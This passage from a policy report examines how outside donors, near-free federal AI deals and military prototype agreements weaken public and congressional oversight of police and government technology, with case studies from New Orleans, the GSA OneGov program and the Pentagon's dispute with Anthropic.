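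The police had little control over the system. In September 2025, Project NOLA cut off their remote access to its cameras because someone in city government had given its footage of a homicide to a television producer. Lagarde restored access after meeting Kirkpatrick on November 4, but without the live alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

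Emails obtained by Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, suggest that the pause was only partial. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), written for the national ACLU, reports that in November 2025 officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects to locate. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaint on the ground that sending a photograph is not a "use" of facial recognition. He received no records from after that November, so Stanley's conclusion in April 2026 that the practice continues is a reasonable inference without direct proof.

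A draft revision of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022) would settle part of the dispute. It would let officers use facial recognition to find someone with an outstanding arrest warrant and require them to log requests to any outside organization. It would also limit access to trained police investigators and to outside organizations with a written agreement, which Project NOLA does not have.

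The council has kept a closer watch on technology that the police run themselves. In August 2026 it voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026).

### The operator's defense

Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government system would be. In NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), he said that the cameras hang on private property and that hosts can unplug them if they lose trust in him. He also said he asks police for a case number before each facial recognition search. The network deletes video after 30 days, and Lagarde says he will not search for immigration agents.

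Hosts can unplug their cameras, but they are mostly property owners who want protection from crime. People walking past have no such control and often do not know that the cameras can recognize them. The public also has to rely on Lagarde to keep his promises, and the ACLU of Louisiana notes that immigration agents could subpoena his data. Kirkpatrick, who wants live facial recognition, told NPR that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise".

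Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, said that Lagarde does not have to share information about matches that could be critical evidence in court, because he is neither a city employee nor a contractor. Wollenweber also told Stanley that the network used shared accounts and predictable passwords, and that it sent videos of suspects through publicly accessible folders.

### Did the cameras reduce crime?

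Project NOLA claimed in 2025 that its facial recognition had helped with at least 34 arrests. The Washington Post could not verify that number because the city did not track these arrests and Lagarde publishes only some of his cases. The official route through the state center had contributed to one arrest since October 2022.

The New Orleans jail escape of May 16, 2025 is the best example of how useful Project NOLA's camera network can be to the police. Project NOLA says the state police sent it details of the ten escapees at 10:35 a.m. Its cameras found two of them in the French Quarter less than ten minutes later, and police arrested one. Kirkpatrick confirmed that facial recognition had identified an escapee.

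But a list of successes leaves out the mistakes. Suppose the cameras scan 100,000 faces a day and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, producing ten false alerts. If five people on the watchlist also walk past and the software correctly identifies all five, two-thirds of the day's alerts point to the wrong person. A longer watchlist makes false matches more likely, because a stranger can resemble more of the people on it. Project NOLA wrote in 2023 that its database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals", while NPR counted about 250 people on its active "hot lists" in December 2025.

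The real error rate is unknown. Kirkpatrick announced a review in 2025 of how often matches had been wrong, but the police reportedly kept no records of the alerts (ACLU, 2025). The ACLU cites Randal Reid, whom police arrested after a false match in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. That error came from a search of a still image, which allows more time for checking than a live alert.

Supporters also credit the network with a drop in crime across the city. Jeff Asher, a crime statistics consultant who had earlier run the Palantir analysis for the police, told The Washington Post that violent crime was falling in much of the country at the same time. The City of New Orleans (2026) reported that homicides fell a further 22 percent and nonfatal shootings 19 percent in the first half of 2026. The official alerts to city police had been off for months by then.

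If those alerts had been driving the decline, it should have slowed or reversed without them. This is a weak test, because state and federal agencies still got alerts and some city officers apparently still asked for searches. But the figures don't support the idea that the city's safety depends on the alerts. The cameras probably helped police find some wanted people, but nobody has shown that they lowered the crime rate.

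### How police foundations work

Donors more often give through a police foundation, a private charity that raises money and buys equipment for a police department. The foundation is legally separate from the city, so it does not have to follow the city's tender rules. US charities generally do not have to publish their donors' names, so a council may know what a gift is without knowing who paid for it.

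A foundation's gift of equipment may go to a council vote, as did the plate readers that Los Angeles accepted in January 2026. But a foundation can also arrange a service with a supplier and let the police use it, which may avoid that vote. Palantir's data analysis reached the LAPD through the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a route that Winston describes as a way of avoiding public procurement.

Police normally end up controlling the equipment a foundation provides, so department policy and public-records laws apply to it. That is an advantage over Project NOLA, which kept the cameras, the watchlist and the records.

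Systems that the police pay for may also escape scrutiny. New York's police had a Palantir contract that the city comptroller kept secret for security reasons and that never went to the city council. Aronczyk (2026) reports in *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* that the city's police surveillance systems avoided the public oversight that cities usually require.

### What donors and operators gain

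Donors may sincerely want to reduce crime. Carville called the Palantir project "a case of morality". But a gift can also benefit the giver, and a council would normally weigh that benefit before agreeing to a deal.

New Orleans gave Palantir a place to develop a product, where it could train its software on real police data. Winston found no public record of the company working on predictive policing before it came to the city. Carville's wife, the political consultant Mary Matalin, said of New Orleans in 2014, "We're kind of a prototype." Palantir later patented at least one crime-forecasting system.

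Palantir could also point to its work in New Orleans when selling to future customers. Its staff approached the Chicago police in late 2013 and eventually offered them a similar package for $3 million. A 2014 sales email cited "proven outcomes" in reducing homicides in New Orleans. Chicago never tested or bought the software, though Palantir later sold forecasting tools to foreign governments. Project NOLA earned much of its $806,724 in 2023 revenue from fees that towns outside New Orleans pay to join its network. New Orleans pays nothing, and Project NOLA first used facial recognition citywide there.

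Influence over police priorities is harder to prove. The evidence is weak for Palantir, since reducing murders was already the mayor's priority. The evidence is stronger for Project NOLA, whose facial recognition cameras are mainly in the French Quarter and two other central districts because businesses there agreed to host them. Lagarde also follows some people without a request from any agency. Wollenweber says that when someone under arrest appeared to belong to a gang, staff looked up the person's associates on social media and added their pictures to the watchlist.

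## What do near-free AI deals do to Congress's control of spending?

The donors in New Orleans supplied one police force, but since August 2025 AI companies have offered their products to almost the entire US federal government for a dollar or less per agency. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates these deals through OneGov, its program for bargaining with technology companies on behalf of all agencies so that each does not have to sign its own contract.

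An agency that accepts the one-dollar offer is still making a purchase, but it can pay with money that Congress has already appropriated and doesn't have to explain a new expense to anyone. It faces the full price later, when thousands of employees may already rely on the product.

### The offers and what replaced them

GSA announced the first of the AI deals in August 2025, offering ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Anthropic soon matched the price for its Claude models. According to GSA, the offer covered all three branches of government, so members of Congress could also use Claude if their institution approved. Other companies offered lower prices. The table combines the prices in GSA's *OneGov IT*, a public list of the program's discounts, with later news about renewals.

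| Product | Promotional price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | Half-price usage from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per agency, later listed as $1 per user | Extended to October 31, 2026, then 40 percent off usage |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | Extended twice, most recently to February 28, 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency or bureau | Original offer runs to March 14, 2027 |
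| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Original offer runs to March 31, 2027 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Free for the first year | Dates vary |

Agencies signed up quickly. A GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That figure counts people with access, who may not all use the tools. OpenAI counted a little over a million users, including those in state and local governments.

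The three most popular offers, for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, were all due to end on September 30, 2026. In August, GSA had not yet told the public what would replace them. OpenAI was the first to agree to new terms, on September 10. GSA (2026) described a 27-month agreement under which agencies pay half the normal price for tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure usage, with no minimum order. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that the new terms are also open to state, local and tribal governments, which brings the number of eligible people to about 23 million.

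Anthropic first kept its old price for another month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). It then also moved to usage pricing, with a smaller discount and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google, the exception, has continued to charge 47 cents, and neither Google nor GSA would comment on the latest extension when asked (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). According to a reseller's page, Gemini customers must eventually renew at a per-user price, which Google has not announced.

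### How an agency places an order

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts with pre-negotiated prices and terms. It added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the catalog the day before it announced the OpenAI deal. An agency that wants one of them usually orders it from a reseller in the catalog. Federal buying rules let an official place a very small order with any suitable company in the catalog without comparing offers, and a $1 order qualifies.

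*OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, an order page from the reseller Carahsoft, lists ChatGPT as a special promotional item. An agency would not owe more if it added users during the promotional year. But it could buy extra credits for advanced models and support packages, some of them priced by the number of users, so its bill could still rise that year.

The subscription did not renew automatically, according to Carahsoft's purchase guide, so someone in the agency had to decide to continue it. This was a safeguard against what happened in Los angeles, where the free cameras in the Palisades loan stayed up long after their term ended. But that person works for the executive branch and may have had only a few weeks to compare the new price with the alternatives.

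### Which check did Congress lose?

An agency that pays $1 for AI easily complies with the fiscal rules described in the first section. It pays from an existing appropriation, so it does not commit money that Congress has not appropriated. The supplier has a paid contract, so it is not a volunteer. The agency also receives no money that it would have to deposit in the Treasury.

The rule against augmentation is a little harder to apply. Agencies accept discounts on ordinary purchases all the time, and a good price does not normally count as an outside contribution, though an objector could call a discount of more than a million dollars a disguised donation. The deals are harder to reconcile with the reason for the rule, which is that an appropriation also limits how large an activity can become. A department can give an AI system to its whole workforce for a dollar, although Congress may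 never have considered whether it should have one.

A free offer is harder to defend legally than one with a token price. A company can give its product away under a formal no-cost contract or with an advance written waiver, which GAO has accepted since 1947, according to ProPublica. It can also add the free product to a contract under which the agency already pays for something else. All three routes can raise disputes about gifts and conflicts of interest, most of which a price of 47 cents avoids.

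Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has taken a much looser position than GAO. He said on a podcast in 2025 that a "gratis" vendor would not need to go through the usual process or sign a conflict-of-interest form, because it is "just giving stuff to the government".

In making the OneGov deals, GSA and the agencies therefore mainly used powers that Congress had delegated to them. Congress decades ago let GSA negotiate contracts for other agencies, and it votes most agencies' money in lump sums, which lets them choose what to buy. GSA and the agencies used both powers lawfully. GSA announced the deals in press releases, so any committee could have held a hearing, and Congress could have barred agencies from spending their funds on these products.

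Congress lost an occasion to ask questions. If an agency had wanted to spend $1.8 million a year on chatbots at the normal price, it would probably have had to defend the cost to its own budget office and the President's, and perhaps to the appropriations committees. Congressional staff might then have asked what the chatbots were for or what would happen to the data. At $1, there was no cost to defend. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, said it was unclear how appropriations and congressional oversight would adapt to central deals like these, and warned of "budget cliffs" when the discounts end.

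One small gap is that no general rule requires a supplier to state what it will charge later before an agency accepts a promotional price. Purchasing officials are supposed to seek commitments on later prices, but Congress does not automatically receive them.

### What would 10,000 users cost?

An agency that gives ChatGPT to 10,000 employees would have paid $1 for the promotional year. OpenAI's normal license fee of $15 per user per month would come to $1.8 million a year. Under the new agreement, OpenAI waives that fee and charges half price for usage.

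The total cost depends on how much employees use the product, so it can't be calculated from the published terms alone. If the agency's 10,000 employees used an average of $10 worth of tokens a month at list price, their usage would come to $1.2 million a year. The agency would pay $600,000 of that with a 50 percent discount, or $720,000 with Anthropic's 40 percent discount.

| Period | OpenAI's terms | Cost per year |
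|---|---|---|
| Promotional year, to September 2026 | $1 per agency | $1 |
| October 2026 to December 2028 | No license fee, half-price usage | $600,000 |
| From January 2029, if the discounts end | $15 monthly fee, full-price usage | $3 million |

The $10 is an assumption, and the real figure could be several times higher. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. If 500 of the 10,000 employees were programmers who each used $500 worth of tokens a month, they would add about $1.5 million a year at half price. Gartner, another research firm, said usage pricing makes costs hard to predict because suppliers don't clearly explain how they count tokens. The agency has to set a limit on usage, since an official who let the bill exceed the available funds could violate the Antideficiency Act.

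A percentage discount also doesn't fix what an agency pays, because the list price can change. GSA called the OpenAI terms "stable, discounted pricing", but an agency with a 50% discount would pay more if the list price rose and less if it fell.

Congress would learn about these costs late. Agencies usually send their budget requests to the President's budget office more than a year before the federal fiscal year starts on October 1. They were therefore preparing their requests for fiscal year 2027 in the late summer of 2025, within weeks of the first $1 deals, when nobody had published a renewal price. OpenAI's renewal price became public three weeks before that fiscal year began.

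An agency could have included a guess at the price in an earlier budget request. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal government's chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that "I don't think it's going to be $1". But the first regular request that can include the actual prices is the one for fiscal year 2028, due in Congress in February 2027. The money would become available in October 2027, more than two years after the first orders and a year after the agency started paying for usage.

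Until then, the agency in this example would have to take the $600,000 from an existing lump sum. The appropriations committees might learn of the cost sooner if the agency had to move a large amount from one program to another. A big department could absorb the cost without telling them, and even the 2028 request may not show it separately from a much larger total for information technology.

### Can the agency still refuse to pay?

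A late vote would matter less if the agency could easily drop the product. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, doubts that it can. In a March 2026 paper, she compared the promotional prices to a loss leader, a product sold below cost to attract customers who will spend more later. The price makes adoption seem "exciting and low risk", she wrote, while the costs of dependence and weaker bargaining power "arrive later".

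Tillipman is concerned that agencies will become locked in to one product through habit, though she does not think they are technically tied to it. Employees save projects in the system, write instructions that work well with it and build their routines around it. The agency may also lose the staff or knowledge it would need to do the work another way. She said at a webinar in August that people usually keep the tool they have because it is "such a pain to migrate". Each month of free use makes leaving harder, so the agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the first order.

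Even an order to stop using an AI tool might not fully work. A Thomson Reuters study found that 27 percent of government professionals said they had used AI tools their organization had not approved. If their agency canceled its subscription, some of them would presumably turn to personal accounts, which would be worse for data security.

Federal purchasing rules recognize a version of Tillipman's problem. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) calls it "buying-in" when a company makes an offer below its expected costs because it expects to recover the loss later, by raising the contract amount after it wins or by getting follow-on contracts "at artificially high prices". The rule survived the recent rewrite of the regulation, and the law firm Schwabe reported that officials kept the part containing it with few deletions.

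The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-2 General* does not prohibit a low bid, but it requires the contracting officer to prevent the company from recovering its losses through contract changes or follow-on contracts that are subject to cost analysis. It also recommends getting a price commitment for as much of the program as is practical. The officer could sign a multiyear contract or include options to buy more later at a price the company names at the start.

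The OneGov offers fit the first half of the definition, since $1 cannot cover the cost of running a chatbot for a whole agency. It is harder to show that they fit the second half. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge less than their list prices, which does not look artificially high, though they might have offered larger discounts without the dependence. The duty to stop a company from recovering its losses also has limited effect here, because the government does not usually do a cost analysis when it buys a commercial product at a catalog price.

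The advice about price commitments is more useful. In August 2025, GSA could have asked each supplier to name its price for the second and third years. Agencies would then have known the later cost and could have told Congress in time for the 2027 budget. Tillipman's paper proposes public disclosure of the terms and binding prices for the period after a promotion. The second OpenAI agreement partly meets this proposal by fixing the discount until the end of 2028.

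The Department of Health and Human Services was an early test of her argument. It had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. On October 19, 2026, twelve days before the $1 offer was due to end, the department announced that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition to keep the service running until it could hold a competition (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). The department listed needs that several companies can meet, such as chat, drafting and summarizing, but argued that only Claude would do because "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

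That reasoning would justify keeping almost anything an agency already uses. Tillipman told Alder that the notice seemed to be an admission of dependence and that inconvenience is "not a normal justification" for skipping competition. Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, linked the award directly to the end of the $1 offer. Alder was more cautious, because the notice did not identify which of the department's agreements the award would continue. The department described the contract as temporary, so the later competition will be a better test of whether it can leave Anthropic.

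But the same department provides some evidence that an agency can change models, at least when it has built its own application and a president insists. Its Food and Drug Administration ran the Elsa chatbot partly on Claude. It began moving Elsa to Gemini in 2026, after the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products over the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Nobody has published what the change cost.

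Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, argued at the start of the program that the deals were about power more than price. If a few companies run tools that much of the government depends on, a breach or failure at one of them affects many agencies at once. This was a prediction, made without evidence from the deals themselves, which were only weeks old. But the risk it describes would remain even if the suppliers never raised their prices.

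### Microsoft's free upgrades

The best-documented precedent is a set of security upgrades that Microsoft gave the federal government from 2021. Russian hackers had broken into several agencies, partly through a flaw in a Microsoft product, and President Joe Biden asked technology companies to help. Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services. It also offered agencies its G5 license, which includes advanced security tools, free for up to a year. Most had been using the G3 license. The G5's retail price was nearly 60 percent higher, and agencies had resisted buying it for years, according to ProPublica, which interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer.

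Earlier in 2021, Microsoft had offered agencies a free one-year trial of a tool for investigating attacks, but fewer signed up than it had hoped. This time it sent consultants, who worked inside the agencies, installing the upgrades and training staff. Former salespeople said the aim was to make the product "sticky". One of them, who had worked inside the Defense Department, called paid renewals "the end game".

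The former salespeople said that every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, was paying for the G5 after renewals in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies upgraded too. Microsoft's staff also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival security products that the G5 made redundant. Dropping those products would make it harder to return to the old arrangement.

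Microsoft provided the consulting under gratuitous service agreements, in which it waived payment, and the software upgrades as a "100% discount" on contracts that agencies already had. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought the offer might violate a rule against accepting gratuities from companies that want government business, though he knew of no case that had applied the rule this way. If he is right, the upgrades evaded the rule rather than using a gap in it.

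Microsoft replied that it had acted at the administration's request, that agencies were free to choose another supplier, and that they kept the upgrades because the products worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested several companies' products and followed the law. Most of ProPublica's main sources were anonymous, and the most prominent named source had moved to a competitor. No one can know how many agencies would have bought the G5 anyway after such a serious attack. Still, the Defense Department had for years refused to pay for it, and changed its mind after having it installed free for a year.

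The AI companies have copied parts of this approach. OpenAI brought in the consulting firms Slalom and Boston Consulting Group to help agencies deploy ChatGPT and train their staff, according to Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*. Anthropic promised technical support to help agencies build Claude into their work quickly. Agencies need this help to use the products safely, but it also makes the products harder to remove.

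The comparison has limits because Microsoft was adding features to software that already ran on most government computers, while an agency can order ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together and see which one its staff prefer. Three suppliers with similar products have less power over a customer than one dominant supplier. Google kept charging 47 cents after its rivals moved to usage pricing, which suggests that the three companies are still competing for federal users.

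### GSA's case for the deals

GSA presents the year of $1 access as a trial. Laura Stanton, who then led its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". A year of use does give an agency something to bargain with. Barbaccia expected suppliers to base their new prices on each agency's usage and to explain their costs, which he considered an improvement on many government technology contracts.

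Stanton also argued that pooling demand gives the government more leverage. Agencies that buy separately pay different prices for the same software and accept different terms. A small agency could hardly have negotiated half-price tokens alone. Tillipman objects that the government gives up part of this leverage if it negotiates the long-term price only after its employees rely on the product.

Central bargaining also weakens accountability. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, told FedScoop that a contract should be tied to what a particular agency needs from its contractor. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates the general terms and another agency uses the product. Some officials were unsure which agency should hold the supplier to its promises. A congressional committee looking into a failure could also have trouble determining whom to question.

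GSA's main evidence for the program is the money saved. Stanton put the total at $1.6 billion in August 2026, and GSA raised the figure to about $1.68 billion in September, including about $1.4 billion from AI. By GSA's count, roughly 3.5 million federal employees had gained access, so the AI savings come to about $400 each, compared with the $180 a year that OpenAI would normally charge for a license.

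The figure is hard to judge without knowing what GSA compared the promotional prices with. If GSA counted the full price of a license for everyone who gained access, it included many people whose agencies would never have bought one. An agency that pays $1 for a product it would otherwise have done without has saved nothing, even if the product is useful. The savings also come from a period when suppliers charged almost nothing, and those savings will shrink as agencies pay for usage.

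Washington Technology's *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025) doubts that Microsoft would give up the $3.1 billion in revenue implied by GSA's announcement of their agreement, and considers it more likely that the companies have worked out how to turn the discounts into growth. The columnist asked GSA for the contract numbers to track what agencies were spending, then filed a public records request when GSA did not respond. Congress can ask for the same records directly, and would need them to compare the claimed savings with what agencies pay after the promotional year.

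## Who sets the rules when the military buys AI by prototype agreement?

Civilian agencies got their near-free chatbots through a catalog of ordinary federal contracts. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, often buys AI through an "other transaction agreement" instead. Congress has exempted these agreements from most purchasing rules, so officials and the company negotiate nearly every term.

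In July 2025 the department chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototypes of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. By February 2026 it was in open conflict with Anthropic over limits on using the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Congress did not vote on either limit before the department acted.

### How the agreements work

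An other transaction is an agreement other than a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Congress first let the Pentagon's research agency use them in 1989, for research only and for a limited time. It later made the power permanent, extended it to the whole department and allowed its use for prototypes and production, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The agreements are meant to attract companies that avoid military work because of slow contracting, burdensome accounting rules or fear of losing control of their intellectual property.

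The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which gives ordinary contracts standard clauses on matters such as costs and disputes, does not apply to prototype agreements. These agreements, a type of "other transaction", contain only the protections that the two sides write into them. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* still requires officials to hold a competition where practicable and follow the usual procurement ethics rules.

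The agreement must also meet one of four conditions. The most common is that a "nontraditional defense contractor" plays a significant part. Agreements that met this condition received about 94 percent of the money from 2021 to 2024. The category is broad enough that GAO includes Microsoft, which received $1.7 billion through these agreements in those four years. Another condition is that at least a third of the project's cost comes from outside the federal government. In that case, Congress has approved in advance the kind of private contribution that the augmentation rule normally forbids.

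The statute's definition of a prototype includes a pilot of commercial technology for defense purposes, so an existing AI model can qualify if the military wants to try it in a new role. How much Congress learns about the project depends on its price.

| Type of agreement | Who must justify it in writing | When Congress learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | No special justification | In an annual report |
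| Prototype, above $100 million and up to $500 million | The head of the contracting office | In an annual report |
| Prototype, above $500 million | The agency's senior procurement executive | At least 30 days before |
| Follow-on production, above $100 million | A senior acquisition or research official | When the department makes the award |

Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and had a ceiling of $200 million, as Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). At that size, the head of the contracting office had to find that an other transaction was essential to the project's success, but nobody had to tell Congress beforehand. The statutory thresholds apply to each agreement separately, so four agreements of $200 million each would total $800 million without triggering the advance notice required at $500 million.

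If the prototype succeeds, the department can give the same company a production contract without a new competition, as long as it chose the company competitively the first time. The department decides whether the prototype succeeded, and the statute does not define success or require a published evaluation, so these prototypes can have the same weakness as the Los Angeles police pilot. In 2018, for example, the department ordered a prototype of a new system for background checks, which it planned to deploy fully in 2019. The project was delayed, but the responsible agency awarded a production agreement in 2021 and had committed $324 million to it by April 2025.

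### What Congress learns afterwards

In 2016 the Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through other transactions for prototypes and production, and in 2024 it committed more than $18 billion. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made other transactions the default for the department's main software programs, and a month later President Trump ordered officials to prefer them for defense purchases.

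GAO found that the department does not know how many of its prototypes lead to production. It records production awards made through other transactions, but has no reliable way to track prototypes that continue under ordinary contracts. For its 2023 report to Congress, staff collected those cases by hand and listed 48, of which only seven were correct. Most of the others were misclassified, because they were other transactions rather than ordinary contracts. Officials blamed a data field that they had accidentally left out of the request to staff and have since restored. They also agreed to build a proper tracking system.

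About half of the prototype money passes through consortia, groups of companies and universities with a common manager. GAO checked 2,431 consortium records and found that in 395 of them the department had named the manager instead of the company doing the work. This problem matters less for the four AI agreements, because the companies that signed them are publicly known.

The annual report also arrives late. In April 2025 the department was still compiling its report for the fiscal year that ended the previous September. If it kept to the same schedule the next year, Congress did not have the report covering the July 2025 agreements when the conflict with Anthropic began.

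Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the company's records. The requirement does not cover a company that, in the previous year, signed no other agreement giving the government audit access. This exception helps newcomers, which the program is meant to attract but which the government knows least about. Officials can waive the requirement in other cases if they first notify Congress and GAO.

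Some military buyers seem to value the ordinary rules. Of 18 weapons programs GAO examined, ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts after the prototype stage. Officials said those contracts gave them more insight into costs and reduced the risk of overpaying. The sample was small and did not represent the whole department, but the finding suggests the exemptions are more useful for starting a project than for running it at scale.

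Secrecy adds to these problems. Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, that basic facts about which AI systems the Pentagon uses, and how well they work, are often hidden from both Congress and the public. The military's inventories of AI systems are secret, though its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects in 2023. Because many of the systems are proprietary, the Pentagon may lack the data to check them. The Brennan Center campaigns for tighter limits on government surveillance, and its claim about Congress is broad. Members of the defense and intelligence committees can get classified briefings, although these help only if members know which systems to ask about.

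### Anthropic's two limits

The military began using Claude in 2024. One route was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which commanders use to find and choose targets. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion. Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet safe to use for either purpose.

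In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. He also told them to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The January memo conflicted with agreements the department had already signed. Tension had also risen because the military had reportedly used Claude in its attack on Venezuela, in which it captured President Nicolás Maduro.

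On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label more typically given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The administration also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3, and three days later the department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove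 Claude.

If the department simply disliked the terms, it could have wound down its agreements and bought from another supplier. It went further and used two laws that let it exclude risky suppliers, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

Judge Rita Lin in California sided with Anthropic in March. In the summer, she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. In her order, she described the government's record of its reasons as "slim".

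The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, ruling 2 to 1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

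On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

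The 180-day period for removing Claude ended in early September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Even if the company eventually wins, the military will have had months to replace Anthropic's models.

### OpenAI's "any lawful use" terms

Hours after Hegseth's announcement on February 27, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. The two sides had negotiated for only a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". OpenAI did not say whether the deal was an other transaction, an ordinary contract or something else, so outsiders cannot tell which dispute rules apply.

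The published terms allow any lawful use and refer to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After a public backlash, Altman posted an amendment on X on March 2 that, consistent with applicable laws, bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement.

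Tillipman points out that much depends on the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the system to map a foreign smuggling network from phone location data, which the military can already buy from companies. The result includes the movements of 300 Americans who happened to visit the same places. The Pentagon could call this foreign intelligence with some incidental data, while a critic could call it domestic surveillance. The published terms do not define the word, and the Pentagon would interpret it first.

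OpenAI says its real protection is technical. The model runs only on cloud servers, where the company controls its safety software, and staff with security clearances can check how the military uses it. This could stop a prohibited use as it happens, which a contract alone cannot do. But if the software blocks a use the Pentagon considers lawful, the published terms do not settle which side prevails. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect OpenAI to remove the block. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and predicted that a competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

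### Is a contract the right place for these rules?

Tillipman calls this system "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate. The parties to a contract can amend it in private within days, whereas legislators debate a statute in public and must vote again to change it. A contract also binds only the parties that signed it, while a statute applies to everyone, so the limits on military AI vary from one supplier to the next. Those limits may also depend on whether the military gets a model directly from its developer or inside another company's product, as it did with Claude in Palantir's system.

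Enforcement is also weak. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that believes the government is breaking the terms must usually keep working and seek money later. An other transaction falls outside the statute that governs those disputes, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. It could end the agreement, but by then the military may already have used the system in the forbidden way. The company may not even be able to withdraw its system if the military depends on it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use its powers to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

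The opposing view also appeals to democratic accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the American people. In its view, a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

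The institute is right that nobody elected Anthropic. The company's limits were also a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon found another supplier within hours. If Americans' protection from mass surveillance depended on which company held the contract, they could lose it whenever the Pentagon changed suppliers.

But the institute's argument is a stronger case for public control over these decisions than for leaving them to the defense secretary. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and an "any lawful use" clause restricts the military only as much as the law does. The main standard for autonomous weapons, "appropriate levels of human judgment," comes from a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite.

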